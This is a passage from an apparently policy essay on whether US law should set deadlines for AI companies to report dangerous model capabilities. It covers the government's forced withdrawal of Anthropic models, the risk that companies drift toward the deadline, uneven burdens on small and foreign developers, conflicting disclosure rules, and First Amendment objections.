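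According to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., also without details of the security concern. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the shutdown. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new models.

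Older disputes probably contributed. Anthropic had fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Officials had also learned that the company gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the government had singled out one company.

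The episode shows that officials can force a model off the market about a day after an outside warning, without giving written reasons. Because the warning came from outside the company, the episode doesn't show that officials punish companies for reporting their own findings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government.

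So far that is a prediction, and Anthropic did the opposite. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after the company agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), including one to investigate significant jailbreaks "quickly" and notify the government. Anthropic didn't specify a number of days. It made the promise under heavy pressure, so other companies might react differently.

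Staying silent did not protect Anthropic either. None of these accounts mentions the company telling officials about Amazon's finding before Jassy did. If it had immediately sent a notice that included the results from other models, officials would at least have heard its case before the phone calls began. The notice might have made no difference, given the state of relations.

Limits on how officials use a report would help only partly. Moran's bill would even protect drafts and messages written solely to prepare a report, but none of its limits would have applied in June, because the information came from another company by telephone. Developers also need officials who restrict a model to give written reasons, a chance to answer within days and an expiry date, whoever supplied the evidence. The FRONTIER Act's procedure for suspending models includes some of these protections.

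Complete immunity would go too far. If a report shows that a model due for release next week could help someone kill thousands of people, officials must be able to stop the release. The law can still guarantee that a company won't be fined merely for having found the capability.

### Does the limit become the normal time?

A company that would have reported on day two may wait until day seven if the law allows it. Its lawyers then have five more days to edit the notice, which still counts as on time. Anthropic sent notices of its models' break-ins within three days of discovering them, and a 15-day limit could have encouraged it to take longer.

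Figures from other fields are somewhat reassuring, because organisations generally did not use all the time they were allowed. Software makers beat Project Zero's 90-day limit by weeks on average, and health officials often passed on news of an outbreak the same day. But the figures don't show how fast these organisations would have been without a limit, and most of them had less to lose from being prompt than an AI company with a launch approaching.

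A coordinator could check its own records for drift toward the deadline. If 100 reports under a seven-day limit arrived evenly across the week, about 29 would come in the last two days. If 60 came in those two days, companies would probably be waiting for the deadline.

The law can discourage companies from waiting until the deadline by requiring a report "without delay, and within seven days at most", as the EU's AI Act does with its two-week limit. It would be hard to prove that a company could have reported sooner, though employees' messages might show it. If the limit is short, waiting does fairly little harm, since reporting on day seven instead of day two uses about 4 per cent of a four-month lead time.

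### Uneven burdens

A small developer can write a half-page notice as easily as a large one, but it may have nobody on duty to meet a 24-hour limit at a weekend. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for a warning, but still requires them to send it. An AI law could do the same. It should not exempt small developers from reporting, because a five-person company could build a dangerous tool for designing viruses.

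Open-weight models are a harder case. Moran's bill treats anyone who substantially modifies a covered model as its developer if the Commerce Department decides that the change takes the model over a danger threshold. A student who downloads a model and trains it further could then have seven days to report, with a possible fine of $2 million a day. Most such people would be unaware of the duty, and officials would not know who they were. Requiring the original developer to test modifications that others could easily make, before releasing the model, would be more useful.

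A foreign developer may ignore the deadline. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that matched Fable 5's demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Moran's bill would let Commerce investigate abroad where other laws allow it, but an American subpoena is hard to enforce in China. According to Recorded Future, China's rule on software flaws prohibits disclosing them to foreign entities, so a Chinese company whose model found serious flaws might break the law by warning the United States.

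The coordinator would therefore learn more about American models than about Chinese ones. Government testers can partly fill this gap when a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, because they can run the model themselves. But they would still learn of the danger only after release, when anyone could use the model.

### Conflicting limits

One discovery can start several deadlines. Suppose that on Monday 5 April 2027 a company's new model finds an unknown flaw in software the company sells in Europe and China, and the company sees that attackers are already exploiting it. The European warning is due on Tuesday and the Chinese report on Wednesday. If Moran's bill were law and the model's capability were serious enough, the company would also have to report that capability to Washington by the following Monday.

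These duties can also conflict. According to the law firm Linklaters, American export rules require a licence for activities related to disclosing software flaws, while China's rule requires an American company's Chinese subsidiary to report such flaws within two days. A company that cannot get a licence in time must break one of the two rules.

The order in which a finder tells people can also matter. In November 2021 a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software program, and privately told its maintainers. China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told the ministry (Atlantic Council). An American review board worried that the sanction would discourage researchers from following good disclosure practice (Duo).

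A law on AI capabilities should never penalise a finder for warning a defender first. Federal and state offices should accept the same form and treat a notice to one as a notice to all. Allied governments could agree to do the same, but China is unlikely to join them, so companies that operate there will still face some conflicts.

### Constitutional objections

In the United States, a company might argue that a duty to report violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Congress has not enacted a deadline for reporting capabilities, so no court has ruled on one.

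Courts give governments the most room to require disclosure when the information is plain fact. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising. A test score, a date and a model's name are facts of that kind, but the comparison is imperfect because a confidential report to the government is not an advertisement.

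Requiring companies to report opinions is legally riskier than requiring facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that the social media company X was likely to win its challenge to part of a California law. The law made platforms tell the state how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI company could argue that a duty to state whether its model threatens "catastrophic" harm similarly forces it to take a position on a disputed question. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by asking for test results in the first notice and letting officials judge how dangerous the capability is.

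Reports could also expose trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe a company compensation if it reveals trade secrets it promised to keep confidential. That ruling is a reason to guard the reports carefully, but it does not prevent the government from requiring them. Moran's bill would exempt reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws and let companies that file them keep their trade-secret protection. O'Brien and colleagues' proposal to leave training techniques out of reports would also put fewer trade secrets at risk.

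The First Amendment could restrict the government's response to a report more than it restricts a duty to report. Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the June order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A duty to send a private notice does not stop anyone from publishing or selling a model.

### Which objections apply to any deadline?

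Some harm would remain however well Congress wrote the law. A thief could learn something from even a short notice, and some early notices will be wrong. Both harms grow with the number and detail of the notices, which is a reason to keep the list of reportable capabilities short. Officials must keep the power to act on an imminent danger, so companies will always have some reason to fear reporting. Many foreign developers, and people who modify models anonymously, will not report at all.

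The other objections depend on how legislators write the rule. They decide whether a first notice must include the method, whether it must give facts or opinions, whether intelligence agencies may use it, and whether one form satisfies several offices. They also set the maximum time allowed for reporting and the penalty for a small developer that misses the deadline. Badly drafted deadlines could discourage testing or overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports.

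Retaliation and conflicting duties can harm companies even without a capability deadline, as Anthropic and Alibaba found. A deadline would make both more common if it produced more reports and changed nothing else. If a law lets officials shut down a model on an unconfirmed notice, or lets intelligence agencies use the reports for attacks, the legislature should fix those provisions before it sets a deadline.
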